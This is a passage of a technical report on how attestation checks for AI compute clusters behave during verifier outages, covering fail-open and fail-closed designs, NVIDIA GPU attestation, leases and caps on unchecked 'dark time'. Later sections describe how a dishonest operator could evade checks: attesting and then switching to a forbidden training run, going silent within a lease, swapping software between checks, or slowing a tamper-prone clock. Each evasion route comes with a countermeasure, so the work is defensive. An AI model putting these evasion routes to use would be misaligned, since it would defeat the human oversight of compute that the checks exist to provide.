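Google lets customers choose whether clusters on their own premises fail open or closed. These clusters send each request to the Binary Authorization service in Google's cloud through a module that is set to Ignore, which makes it fail open. Google Cloud tells customers who want to fail closed to change that value to Fail.

### Refusing new work and leaving running work alone

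An admission webhook only checks requests, so a Pod that is already running keeps running during a webhook outage, whether failurePolicy is set to Fail or Ignore. Setting it to Fail is therefore fail-static, because it blocks new Pods but leaves existing ones running.

*Static stability using Availability Zones*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses a more general term for systems that behave this way. It calls a design "statically stable" if everything it was doing before a dependency failed continues to work, even if it stops receiving new information. AWS separates the control plane, which makes changes such as starting a virtual machine, from the data plane, which keeps existing resources working. In EC2, its service for renting virtual machines, each physical server keeps a local copy of the information it needs to route its machines' traffic. Existing machines can therefore still send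 and receive data if the control plane fails, though customers may be unable to start new ones.

AWS gives two main reasons for protecting the data plane this way. Most customers care more about the machines they are already running than about starting new ones, and the control plane is more likely to fail because it has more components.

The drawback is that servers miss updates. AWS mentions that a server might not receive a new security group rule, which controls the traffic a virtual machine may send or receive. Similarly, a cluster that keeps running without its verifier will go on trusting a machine even if the manufacturer has just withdrawn approval for the machine's firmware.

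Google's example of the dying Pods also applies to fail-static. Running work is safe at first, but machines break, and the cluster shrinks if it can't admit replacements. AWS deals with this by running spare capacity before anything fails. A service spread over three Availability Zones (separate sites) gets 50% more capacity than it needs, so each zone normally runs at about 66% of its tested load. If one zone fails, the other two can take over its work without starting new machines. AWS's *Static stability* recommends, as a general rule, removing control planes from the recovery path.

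Operators can prepare for a verifier outage by attesting spare machines in advance. Suppose a cluster loses ten machines a day and keeps 30 attested spares idle. It could replace its losses for three days without a verifier, if the spares' attestation results stay valid that long. Spares are expensive when the machines are accelerators, but they let the operator refuse unchecked machines during a short outage without losing capacity.

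### Hosts that fail attestation

Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes how Azure attests hosts, the physical servers that run customers' workloads. A security chip in each host records the startup sequence as a chain of hashes, combining each new measurement with the previous value, which makes the record hard to forge. The host sends its startup log to the Host Attestation Service, which compares it with a policy. A host that passes receives credentials that only it can unlock and uses them to obtain further permissions.

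The rest of the fleet does not trust a host that fails attestation, and all communication to and from it is in effect blocked. The failure also opens an incident, and investigators look for the cause, which might be a factory misconfiguration or tampering in the data centre. Microsoft repairs the host only after the investigation is finished, and the host can then try to rejoin the fleet.

That procedure deals with a host that the service has examined and rejected. Microsoft's article does not say what happens when the service is unreachable. A host that is starting up would probably stay out, since it needs the credentials to get any further permission. For a host already running, the outcome depends on how often it has to attest again and whether its credentials expire. The article doesn't cover either, or say whether a host that missed a check would go through the same investigation as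 one that failed.

Microsoft runs the Host Attestation Service in a locked-down environment inside every Azure cluster, which suggests it has tried to limit outages of the admission check. A network fault between clusters shouldn't cut a host off from the service, but a bad policy sent to every cluster could still affect them all.

### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

Google had a failure of roughly that kind in a service called Service Control, which helps decide whether each request to Google Cloud's application programming interfaces (APIs) is authorised, complies with policy, and falls within the customer's usage quota. Service Control does not attest machines, but like an attestation verifier, it performs checks that many other services depend on.

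Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reproduces Google's status messages and incident report. On 29 May, Google added code to Service Control for extra quota checks. Engineers released it one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual release never tested it. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields went into the database, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, tried to use data that wasn't there, and crashed, then restarted and crashed again.

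Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code had an off switch, called the "red-button", which was ready after about 25 minutes. The engineers had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes, and the smaller regions began to recover first.

Recovery in us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the many copies of Service Control there all accessed the same database at once when they restarted, overloading it. Google had not built in randomised exponential backoff, in which a program waits longer after each failed attempt and adds a random delay so that the copies don't all retry together. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases.

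In its first summary, Google said the incident lasted three hours, from 10:49 to 13:49. Two outside measurements roughly agree. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, found that it lasted over two and a half hours, and *Incident Review* (2025), by GitLab, a software company that was affected, recorded 2 hours and 56 minutes. Pingoru lists 7 hours and 27 minutes because it includes the slow recovery of individual products. The last to recover, at 18:18, was Vertex AI Online Prediction, Google's service for running AI models.

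Google said that existing virtual machines and data streams kept running, so its infrastructure was statically stable to that extent. BTW Media's *One policy, every region* explains that applications can continue existing work in such an outage, but have problems when they need a new machine, a configuration change or a decision about credentials. Applications that needed fresh authorisation for each request were not statically stable. ThousandEyes saw Spotify users' requests repeatedly refused, even though the users stayed logged in.

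The errors varied with the state of each copy of Service Control. ThousandEyes inferred that some copies had crashed and returned nothing, while others took the blank fields to mean that the user had no permissions. Those copies returned what looked like a proper refusal, although they had no valid policy to base it on.

A verifier with blank or corrupted reference measurements could make the same mistake and report every healthy machine as noncompliant. An operator that automatically isolates each machine that fails could then isolate its entire fleet. The operator could prevent this by limiting how many machines the system may isolate in an hour without human approval, and by treating a sudden mass failure as a probable fault in the verifier.

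The outage also took down Google's system for telling customers about outages, so the first notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their own monitoring too, because they ran it on Google Cloud.

Google promised to rebuild Service Control in separate parts, so that each function is "isolated and fails open". Service Control would then still serve API requests if one of its checks failed, according to Google's report, republished in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Google's engineers had already achieved this by hand during the outage by bypassing the faulty quota check.

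Failing open makes sense for quotas. If some customers exceed their limits for three hours, Google loses a little capacity. Failing open would be much more dangerous for permissions, since one customer might gain access to another's data. Google didn't say in its report whether its promise to fail open covers both. It also promised better error handling and a slower spread of new policy data. Either might have prevented or contained the crash without changing the default.

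The restart surge matters whether the operator fails open or closed. If 10,000 machines need a new attestation result when the verifier comes back, and all request it in the same second, they may bring the verifier down again. Spreading the requests over ten minutes would reduce the load to about 17 a second. Under fail-closed, the last machines in the queue would stay idle for those extra minutes, so the effective outage would be longer than the verifier's downtime.

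### Emergency overrides

Operators also need a way to overrule the checker. They call this "break-glass", after the glass over a fire alarm. Unlike failing open, it is used only when a person decides to use it, and it can override a real refusal as well as a missing response.

To override Binary Authorization, the person deploying an image adds a break-glass label to the Pod's specification, and GKE then admits the image even if it violates the policy (Google Cloud, *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*). *View audit logs for GKE* gives the search terms for finding each use of the label afterwards. On Cloud Run, another Google service for running containers, the person must give a written justification, which is saved in the log. Images that GKE admitted because the checker was down also appear in the audit logs, and *Viewing audit logs* covers them under a separate heading, so an auditor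 can tell an outage from a deliberate override.

An override that depends on the checker is useless when the checker is down. With Kubernetes's ImagePolicyWebhook, a user can attach a break-glass note to a Pod, perhaps with a support ticket number, but the API server only passes the note to the policy service, which decides whether to honour it. If that service is unreachable, the defaultAllow setting determines whether the Pod is admitted, regardless of the note. Kubernetes also does not check that the note is true.

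*Dynamic Admission Control* gives an example of an override that works during an outage. The API server itself checks whether the user has a special break-glass permission and, if so, skips the webhook. Only people the administrator chose beforehand can use the override. Gatekeeper's emergency procedure is cruder, since deleting the webhook's configuration removes the check for everyone until somebody restores it.

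A log deters misuse only if someone other than its writer reads it. Within a company, a security team can review the engineers' overrides. If the company itself is under suspicion, that review is not enough, because the company controls both the override and the log.

### Why an operator can afford to fail open

The operator's choice can be put as a comparison of costs. Let *q* be the probability that a request arriving during an outage is bad, *B* the cost of admitting a bad one, and *G* the cost of refusing a good one. Failing open is cheaper on average when

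*q* × *B* < (1 − *q*) × *G*

If one request in 10,000 is bad and each wrongful refusal costs $100, failing open is cheaper unless a bad request costs about $1 million or more. These numbers are invented, but a cluster operator can make reasonable estimates of its own.

The operator bears most of the loss from either mistake. Refusing good work loses it revenue and annoys its customers, while admitting a malicious image damages its own systems and reputation. Customers share both losses, as they did in June 2025, but they can take their business elsewhere, so the operator has a reason to consider their losses too.

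Because the operator owns the machines, it can also go through the log after an outage, find the images it admitted without checking, and shut them down. This reduces *B*, although it can't recover data that an intruder has already copied.

The probability *q* is low as long as outages are accidental and unrelated to who is asking for admission. An attacker who can disable the checker before deploying a bad image makes *q* much higher, which is why Kubernetes recommends failing closed for critical controls. An outside party that relies on the operator's attestation would suffer much of the harm from a wrong admission, while the operator would suffer most of the harm from a wrong refusal. The outside party also can't shut down a machine in someone else's building after the verifier comes back.

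## What happens to GPU attestation when the vendor's services are unreachable?

Google and Microsoft run the services that check their own machines, so their engineers can repair or bypass those services. An operator of NVIDIA GPUs has less control, because NVIDIA supplies the reference measurements and revocation data for its chips and often runs the verifier too. A fault at NVIDIA can therefore make healthy GPUs fail attestation.

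GPU attestation is mainly used for confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a workload inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. This lets a developer run a valuable model on rented hardware without exposing its weights. Attestation shows the developer that the protection is on and the firmware is genuine.

### Three services behind one check

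NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes three cloud services. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is the verifier. The RIM service supplies reference integrity manifests (RIMs), signed files of reference measurements for firmware and drivers. An OCSP service reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate.

NRAS depends on the RIM and OCSP services. According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and NVIDIA, it fetches the RIMs that match the GPU's evidence, calls the OCSP service when it validates the signatures on the RIMs and the evidence, and then returns a signed result. NRAS can therefore be running normally and still be unable to complete a check because one of the other services is unreachable.

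In a sample result published by Intel (2026), the verifier fetched two RIMs for each GPU, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. It also obtained the OCSP status of three certificate chains, one behind the GPU's own signature and one behind each RIM. If each of the three services were up 99.9% of the time and failed independently, a check that needed all of them would be unavailable for about 26 hours a year, compared with about nine hours for a check that needed only one.

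The result has separate fields for whether the verifier fetched a RIM and whether the measurements matched, so a relying party could tell a missing RIM from altered firmware. It also has one overall true-or-false field, which Intel recommends as the main one to check. A relying party that checks only the overall field can't tell the two cases apart.

Customers can avoid NRAS by running the verifier themselves. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes software that collects and checks the evidence on the customer's side but still uses the RIM and OCSP services. NVIDIA also sells Trust Outpost, an on-premises system that stores copies of the RIM and OCSP data.

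| Verifier | NRAS | Reference measurements | Revocation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRAS | Needed | NRAS fetches them | NRAS queries the OCSP service |
| Local verifier | Not needed | From the RIM service or a stored copy | From the OCSP service or a stored response |
| Trust Outpost | Not needed | Stored on site | Stored on site |

NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates the local verifier's network dependency as "medium" but also claims "zero network dependencies after initial setup". The second claim can hold only while the verifier has the right RIMs and acceptable revocation data stored. On an isolated network without them, the OCSP request times out.

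### When Intel depends on NVIDIA

A GPU's protection depends on a TEE on the main processor, which sets up the encrypted channel to the GPU and manages the data passing through it, so customers usually want both attested. Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, offers this as "composite attestation". It verifies the processor's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS, and includes NRAS's result in its own signed token.

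If NRAS times out or is unavailable, the composite request ends in an error and Intel issues no token, even for the processor, which it can verify without NVIDIA. A client that then requested a token for the processor alone and accepted it as sufficient would be failing open for the GPU.

A slow NRAS can have the same effect, because the nonce may expire before the check finishes. Intel recommends that client software retry, but once the nonce has expired, a retry needs a new nonce and new evidence. Resending the old bundle would fail even if NRAS had recovered.

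Intel Trust Authority can use a local NVIDIA verifier instead of calling NRAS for a verdict, but the RIMs and certificate status still come from NVIDIA. Intel is still improving how the local verifier handles errors and aims to match NRAS in a later release. Customers should test what it does during an outage before relying on it as a backup.

### What NVIDIA promises about availability

NVIDIA's availability promise depends on what the customer pays for. NVIDIA's (2025) terms for its free research and development tier provide all three services "AS-IS", without a service-level agreement, and prohibit production use. This implies that paying customers do have such an agreement. NVIDIA's *rim introduction* describes the RIM service as highly available but gives no uptime percentage.

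Customers identify themselves to NRAS with an API key, a code sent with each request. According to Intel, NRAS may throttle requests sent without a key and doesn't guarantee service-level availability for them. NVIDIA announced that keys would become mandatory on 15 August 2025 and warned that rate limits would significantly slow requests without one after that date. It also planned to offer both free and commercial access, so a key alone may not guarantee availability. However, NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* says keys are optional for now and will become mandatory later.

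Rate limits matter most after a power cut, when a whole cluster restarts. Intel's interface accepts up to eight GPUs per request, so a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would send at least 1,250 requests. If NVIDIA throttled them, the machines still waiting would be in much the same position as during an outage. Once keys are mandatory, a healthy cluster could also lose attestation because its key expired.

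NVIDIA lists NRAS, the RIM service and the OCSP service separately on the public status page for NGC, its cloud platform. On 10 June 2025 NVIDIA reported a general problem with NGC services there that lasted two hours and 40 minutes, but did not say whether it affected attestation. Pingoru's *NVIDIA NGC Outage History*, a third-party record of the same page, lists 14 incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 that lasted almost 71 hours in total. None of the entries names an attestation service.

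That record is mildly reassuring. Most of the long incidents, including one of nearly 23 hours, affected Cloud Functions, a separate NVIDIA product. But some involved shared parts of the platform. NVIDIA's *Issues with Core & Catalog service* (2026) records a fault of about 70 minutes in NGC Core Services on 27 April. Customers create and manage their attestation keys through NGC accounts, so a fault there might also interfere with attestation, though the incident report doesn't show that it did. A status page can also miss short or regional failures, as Chung and colleagues' measurements of web OCSP suggest. Independent measurements of NVIDIA's three services from several locations would be better evidence.

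### Withholding the decryption key

In *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, part of a reference architecture for running protected models, NVIDIA tells customers to fail closed. If collateral has expired or is missing, attestation must fail before the key server releases a key. If the key server's storage is down, the workload must fail closed and give the operator an error they can act on. A GPU that isn't in confidential mode must also cause a refusal.

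In the tests, the key must be withheld whether software has been altered or collateral is missing, but the operator must keep different records. For altered software, the operator keeps a denial that identifies the image or measurement at fault. For missing collateral, it keeps the verifier's error and the name of the missing item. For a key storage outage, it keeps the type of error and the identifiers of the key and the request.

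Withholding a key works well because the machine can't run an encrypted model without it, so nobody has to find the machine and stop it. An engineer on site can change the scheduler's settings or disable a firewall, but neither will decrypt the model. NVIDIA also requires that any emergency administrative access not expose the model or its key.

This depends on the workload needing a key that someone other than the operator holds. A company running another developer's model needs that developer's key. But a company training its own model from scratch starts with random weights and may own all the data, in which case no outsider has anything to withhold.

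It also has little effect on a workload that already has its key. In NVIDIA's test for a key that the model provider has disabled, decryption fails "during boot or startup". A program that decrypted the model an hour earlier has the weights in protected memory and can keep using them. Key release is therefore fail-static, with no time limit by default. The model provider could build a timer into the attested software that erases the weights if no new result arrives, but the timer would need a clock that the operator can't turn back.

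Until then, an outage affects only machines that restart. If 20 machines in a cluster of 1,000 restart each day, a 12-hour outage would idle about ten of them. If the cluster lost power during the outage, all 1,000 would need keys at once and none would get one. Operators would have good reason to postpone reboots and driver updates, including security fixes, until the service came back.

### Keeping copies of the collateral

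An operator can get through many outages by storing collateral in advance. Reference measurements are the easier part to store, because each reference integrity manifest (RIM) belongs to a particular driver or firmware version. NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* shows how to keep RIMs in a local folder. The RIM service doesn't specify how long clients may keep a copy, as IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api* points out, so each client has to apply its own rule. A RIM for the old driver version can't be used to verify the new one, so operators need to fetch the new RIM before updating the driver.

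NVIDIA may withdraw trust from a RIM by revoking the certificate that signed it. This doesn't change a stored copy of the RIM, so the verifier can detect the revocation only through revocation data, which go out of date much faster than the RIM. A sample OCSP response from September 2024 in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours, so a verifier using a stored copy of such a response could miss a new revocation for almost a day.

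How long a stored response lasts in an outage depends on when the verifier fetched it. Suppose many verifiers fetch responses valid for 24 hours at different times of day, and each requests a new one only when the old one expires. About a quarter of the responses would expire during a six-hour outage. If the verifiers renewed every hour instead, each response would have at least 23 hours left when the outage began.

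The cache in NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* deletes a response when it expires or when it reaches an age limit chosen by the customer, whichever comes first. A one-hour limit gives fresher revocation data, but an hour's outage then leaves the verifier without a response, even if the deleted one was valid until the next morning. It would be better to request a new response every hour and keep the old one until it expires, much as Cloudflare did when it stapled OCSP responses for websites.

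Nonces also limit caching. NVIDIA's OCSP service lets a client include a nonce in its request, and Intel's sample result records that the nonces matched. A verifier that requires a matching nonce can't reuse a response to an earlier request. The customer therefore has to choose between proof that the OCSP response is fresh and the ability to continue when the service is unreachable.

Accepting expired OCSP responses during an outage is particularly risky for GPUs, because the certificate chain for the GPU's signature in Intel's sample expires on 31 December 9999. A GPU certificate with that date is valid for the life of the chip, whereas a stolen web certificate stops working when it expires. If someone extracts the chip's signing key, NVIDIA's main remedy is revocation. A verifier that accepted expired responses without limit could trust that key indefinitely.

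Where the verifier runs also affects who can block revocation data. NRAS queries the OCSP service from NVIDIA's side, where the GPU's operator can't easily interfere. A local verifier on a rented machine sends its query through the operator's network, so the operator can block it or, if the verifier doesn't use nonces, replay an old "good" response. A customer who distrusts the operator should run the local verifier outside the operator's network.

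NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* attributes the error for a failed revocation check on a GPU's certificates to a revoked certificate, and advises operators to stop using the device or software and get a replacement. Before discarding a GPU, the operator should confirm that the OCSP service actually returned "revoked".

### Air-gapped sites and other vendors' processors

An air-gapped site has no Internet connection, so its verifiers can never reach NVIDIA's services. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* presents Trust Outpost as the solution, available to customers who reach an agreement with NVIDIA. Trust Outpost keeps copies of RIM and OCSP data on site, but those copies still have to come from NVIDIA. If the OCSP responses are valid for 24 hours, as in the sample, someone has to bring in new ones every day or the site has to accept expired ones. A revocation list might be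 easier to carry because one file covers many certificates. The IETF page shows a certificate, used for signing network-card RIMs, that includes the addresses of both such a list and the OCSP service.

Intel and AMD processors are easier to verify offline than GPUs. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a public draft from the non-profit research organisation MITRE and two security companies, proposes a classification that shows the difference. An AMD or Intel processor can present a chain of certificates that ends at the manufacturer's public root, with no online service in between, so a verifier that has stored the certificates can check the signature itself. A verifier that relies on a result from NRAS must also trust NVIDIA as the operator of that service.

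A data centre can store the certificate chain for each AMD or Intel processor it owns, but it still needs current revocation data and a minimum acceptable firmware version. NVIDIA's local verifier allows nearly the same arrangement if the customer stores the collateral. If a server with an Intel processor relies on NRAS to verify its NVIDIA GPUs, the processor may remain verifiable during an NVIDIA outage while the GPUs do not.

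### Treating silence as failure

NVIDIA's tests cover what happens when a workload requests a key. Spina and colleagues want checks to continue while the workload runs. In their design, software inside the TEE gathers evidence, and an "appraiser" inside or next to the TEE evaluates it. A "publisher" sends the signed verdicts to the relying party, the customer's "enterprise validator", which acts on them, for example by blocking the machine's traffic or withdrawing its access to keys.

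The design has a dead man's switch for a machine that stops reporting. By default, machines report every 60 seconds, and the recommended limit on silence is twice the reporting interval, so a machine can miss one report without being cut off. Both times are adjustable. With these settings, if the last evidence arrived at noon, the publisher would issue a "FAIL" verdict at 12:02 and trigger the withdrawal of trust.

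A broken publisher can't report its own failure, so the validator also enforces a heartbeat rule. If the publisher sends no signed update or keep-alive message within a set time, the validator treats the machine as "Untrusted". An attacker who blocks these messages therefore causes the machine to be refused. Replaying an old "PASS" also fails, because each message must carry a higher number than the last.

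The heartbeat rule doesn't catch a compromised publisher that keeps sending messages but hides a failure. To detect this, Spina and colleagues propose recording verdicts in a public log that nobody can rewrite, so that a customer can compare the log with what the publisher sent. The comparison works only if the log contains the failure, and it may come too late to prevent harm.

Recording a missing response as "FAIL" gives a broken network link the same verdict as altered firmware. A separate code for malfunctions, like the one in Voit and colleagues' draft standard, would distinguish the two in the records. In MITRE's design, any "FAIL" also immediately cancels the machine's outstanding compliance statements, so a broken link is enough to cancel them.

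In this scheme, the GPU verdict can be "PASS", "FAIL" or "N/A", and "N/A" applies when the GPU check is optional and the machine has no GPU. None of these describes a GPU whose evidence the appraiser couldn't check because of an NVIDIA outage. One failed GPU fails the whole machine, so a single unfinished check could take an eight-GPU server out of service.

An NVIDIA outage's effect on running machines depends on how often they repeat the GPU check. The framework checks hardware and software images mainly at startup or deployment, and repeats the checks on running software at each interval. A machine could keep sending reports during the outage if it didn't need a new GPU result. But after a reboot, the framework requires a complete new attestation before the validator trusts the machine again.

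If a deployment did repeat the GPU check every minute, even a short outage at NVIDIA could outlast the two-minute limit. The shortest incident in Pingoru's list of NGC faults lasted 12 minutes. An example in NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* sets a 30-second timeout and allows up to five retries, so one request would take three minutes if every attempt timed out. A machine that waited for that request before reporting would trip the dead man's switch while its software was still retrying.

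If a program has already decrypted its model, the validator has to rely on blocking its network traffic. Blocking it will cut a chatbot off from its users within minutes, but a training job that communicates only inside the cluster could continue unless the validator also controls the cluster's internal network.

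## How long should a machine keep running on its last good result?

A fail-static policy needs a time limit, and leases have been a standard way to set one since the 1980s. A lease is permission that expires unless the holder renews it. During an outage, a machine can keep working until its current lease expires at a known time, and then it fails closed by stopping.

### Permission that runs out

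In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) worked out the idea for file servers at Stanford University. Workstations there kept local copies of files, and a copy became outdated if somebody changed the original. A lease guaranteed a workstation that nobody would change a file for, say, ten seconds without the workstation's approval. If the workstation then crashed or lost its connection, the server waited for the lease to expire before letting anyone change the file.

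The alternative was to let workstations keep their copies indefinitely and notify them of changes. The Andrew file system did this, and a workstation that missed a message could keep using old data until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later. A regulator that relied on sending stop orders to machines would have a worse problem, because the operator could deliberately block the order. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes expiring permission for AI chips because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location. Short-lived web certificates work on the same principle.

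Gray and Cheriton estimated that a ten-second lease on an unshared file would cut checking traffic to a tenth of what checking on every read would need, and that longer leases would save little more. That length doesn't carry over to attestation, because they chose it to reduce the server's load and assumed that failures were rare. An attestation lease has to outlast failures of the verifier, or healthy machines will stop working when their leases expire.

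### The renewal interval and the length of the lease

Suppose a machine renews its attestation result every *r* hours, and each result is valid for *L* hours. The worst time for an outage to begin is just before a renewal, when the machine has already used *r* hours of its lease. A healthy machine is therefore sure to survive an outage of

*L* − *r*

hours. If the outage begins just after a renewal, the machine can last for almost *L*.

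An operator who plans to break the rules gets the most time by renewing the machine's lease, then changing its software and cutting off contact. The machine can then run for up to *L* hours before the lease stops it. This limit is always *r* hours longer than the longest outage a healthy machine is sure to survive.

| Renewal interval (*r*) | Validity (*L*) | Outage a healthy machine is sure to survive | Longest run after going silent |
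|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 23 hours | 24 hours |
| 12 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 1 hour | 7 hours | 6 hours | 7 hours |
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

When *L* = 2*r*, as in the second and last rows, the machine is guaranteed to keep running only through outages up to half as long as the silence the rule permits. Spina and colleagues propose a dead man's switch with this ratio, which leaves little time for an outage.

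Renewing more often is an easy way to let a healthy machine keep running through a longer outage without giving a dishonest one more time, but it puts more load on the verifier. If 100,000 accelerators renewed every hour at evenly spaced times, the verifier would have to check about 28 a second.

The formula assumes that a machine retries frequently after a failed renewal. If it waited a full hour between attempts, the verifier might recover just after one attempt and the lease might expire before the next.

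Past outages give some idea of what *L* should be. Google's authorisation failure in June 2025 lasted about three hours, and Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours in May 2026. A seven-hour lease with hourly renewals would have covered both. A 24-hour lease would have just covered the longest fault recorded on NVIDIA's NGC platform, which lasted nearly 23 hours, but not the two-day outage of Google's certificate-status server in 2018. Petrie suggests making licences valid for "days", to leave time to restore communication by another route.

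### What a day of grace is worth in computation

A regulator of AI clusters may care more about how much a machine can compute unchecked than about how many hours it runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that an international agreement could limit either the total number of operations or the number per second. If the limit is a total, the regulator can convert the grace period into operations and compare that number with the limit.

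Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and an operator has 100,000 accelerators. Each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, meaning operations that contribute to training the model. The following sums are this reference's own. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the cluster can do

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴

operations in a day, or 3.5% of the limit. An operator that went silent once under a 24-hour lease would gain that much. Three days would give it about 10%.

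The figure for each chip matches published results for NVIDIA's H100. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the chip's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Chips in a training run fall well short of their peak because they wait for data and for one another. According to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1's developers reported using 38–43% of the peak on H100 clusters, or about 3.8 to 4.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip.

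The figure may be too low for newer chips. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the B300 a BF16 peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, but average utilisation in pretraining was only 18%, so each chip still did about 4.1 × 10¹⁴. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, reached 8.6 × 10¹⁴ on the same kind of chip using an 8-bit format. They used at most 512 chips, and a cluster of 100,000 might be less efficient. If each chip in the larger cluster did reach that rate, the cluster would use up 7.4% of the limit in a day of silence.

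NVIDIA lists 160 exaflops in 16-bit formats for 40,000 of its later Rubin chips. That is a peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, nearly twice that of the B300. If a regulator fixed *L* in hours, it would therefore allow more unchecked computation with each new generation of chips unless it shortened the lease.

The regulator can also base the lease on how much computation it is willing to leave unchecked. If it accepts 1% of the limit, or 10²⁴ operations, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, could have a lease of about seven hours. At the higher B300 rate, the lease could be only a little over three hours, about as long as the Google outage. A cluster of 10,000 chips could run ten times as long before doing the same amount of unchecked computation, so a regulator might reasonably give smaller clusters longer leases.

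### One success a day

These sums cover a single silence. If every successful check starts a new 24-hour lease, an operator can go silent again and again.

Suppose an operator wants to use its 100,000 chips for a forbidden training run. It loads the approved software at noon, attests every machine, and then switches to the forbidden run. Shortly before noon the next day, it saves its progress, reloads the approved software and attests again, so no lease expires. If it repeats this every day, at 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, it reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, plus the time lost switching.

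If renewals are due hourly, each machine would miss 23 checks in a row every day. Anyone who looked at the record would notice, but a rule based only on the latest result would not detect it. If the verifier's network is unreliable, the pattern might look innocent, because a success each day suggests that the operator is doing its best with a bad connection.

Shortening the lease doesn't solve the problem. With a six-hour lease, the operator would have to switch back four times a day and would lose more time, but it could still spend most of the day on the forbidden run.

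### A cap on total dark time

The remedy is to limit dark time, the total hours in which a machine may be running without a valid, current attestation result. If renewals are due hourly, a result stops being current after an hour, even if the lease lets the machine run longer. A machine attested only once a day therefore has 23 hours of dark time in every 24.

Suppose the regulator allows each machine 24 hours of dark time in any 30 days. If the operator uses 23 of those hours on the first day, it has one hour left until those 23 start to pass out of the 30-day window. The cluster can do at most about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in dark time in any 30 days, so reaching 10²⁶ this way would take more than two years instead of 29 days.

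The allowance has to apply over a rolling window. If it renewed on the first of each month, an operator could run a machine on its last good result for 24 hours at the end of one month and another 24 at the start of the next, with only a brief check in between.

The regulator can enforce the cap through the lease itself. If a machine has *A* hours of its allowance left and renews every *r* hours, the verifier issues a result valid for *L* hours or *r* + *A* hours, whichever is shorter. A machine with six dark hours left and hourly renewals would get a seven-hour lease. A machine with none left would get a one-hour lease and stop at its first missed renewal. The machine doesn't need to keep a record of its dark hours, but the verifier does, and the operator must not be able to erase that record.

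Many short gaps could still give an operator more unchecked time than the cap suggests. If a machine skips every second hourly check, successful checks are two hours apart, but only the second hour counts as dark. The operator could be free to run other software for 48 hours while using only 24 dark hours. The regulator can prevent this by counting all the time since the last successful check whenever a machine misses a renewal. Twenty-four hours without a successful check would then use up the whole allowance.

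The allowance could also be pooled across the cluster. At 24 hours per machine every 30 days, 100,000 machines would share 2.4 million machine-hours. Pooling helps an honest operator that has a persistent fault in one building, but it would also let a dishonest one run 3,333 machines without verification all month. A separate cap for each machine would allow the same total computation, but a regulator worried about small secret projects would prefer it.

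An honest operator could reach the cap through bad luck. The recorded incidents on NVIDIA's NGC platform average about seven hours a month, well under the cap even if all of them had stopped attestation. But the longest incident would have used most of a month's allowance, and a second fault of a few hours in the same 30 days would have stopped healthy machines.

The cap limits only how long a machine can run without a new attestation. An operator could attest on time every hour and switch software between checks. If each switch took 20 minutes, switching over and back would leave 20 minutes in each hour for the forbidden run, which would reach 10²⁶ in about 87 days without a missed check. Surprise checks make this much riskier for the operator. Spina and colleagues recommend that the relying party be able to demand an attestation outside the regular schedule, at any time. An operator caught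 during a forbidden run would then have to reveal the altered software or miss the check, and a missed check would count towards the cap.

### Whose clock measures the lease?

A lease is reliable only if the clock that times it is reliable. Gray and Cheriton noted that a workstation with a slow clock may keep using a lease that has expired by the server's clock. At a minimum, they required clocks whose error grows at a known, limited rate. The server can then state the lease as a duration, so the two clocks don't have to agree on the time of day.

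Ordinary clock error hardly matters for a lease measured in hours, because a clock that runs slow by 50 parts per million loses about four seconds a day. Tampering is a much bigger problem. An operator that slows the machine's clock to half speed turns a 24-hour lease into a 48-hour one.

The operator's clock doesn't matter if someone else enforces the lease. A key server outside the building, or a network gateway that the regulator controls, can use its own clock to check whether a result has expired. But a machine that has to stop itself needs a clock that the operator can't slow down, set back or reset.

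Trusted execution environments often lack a clock they can trust. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how far computers can trust their clocks, finds that software inside these environments usually has to reach timers and the network through the operating system, which the operator may control. Arm's TrustZone is an exception because it can use a secure timer, though flaws in its software can still expose that timer. *TriHaRd* (2025) describes a similar weakness in recent Intel processors. Their built-in counter advances at a fixed rate, but the operating system can change its value, and the software that manages virtual machines can shift or scale the value each virtual machine reads.

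The chip should count each lease from the moment it created the nonce for that renewal, so that any delay in delivery shortens the lease. If a 24-hour lease began when the machine received it, an operator could hold back a signed result for a week and deliver it during an outage. Gray and Cheriton similarly subtracted the delivery time and an allowance for clock error from the time the workstation could use the lease.

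### Counting operations instead of hours

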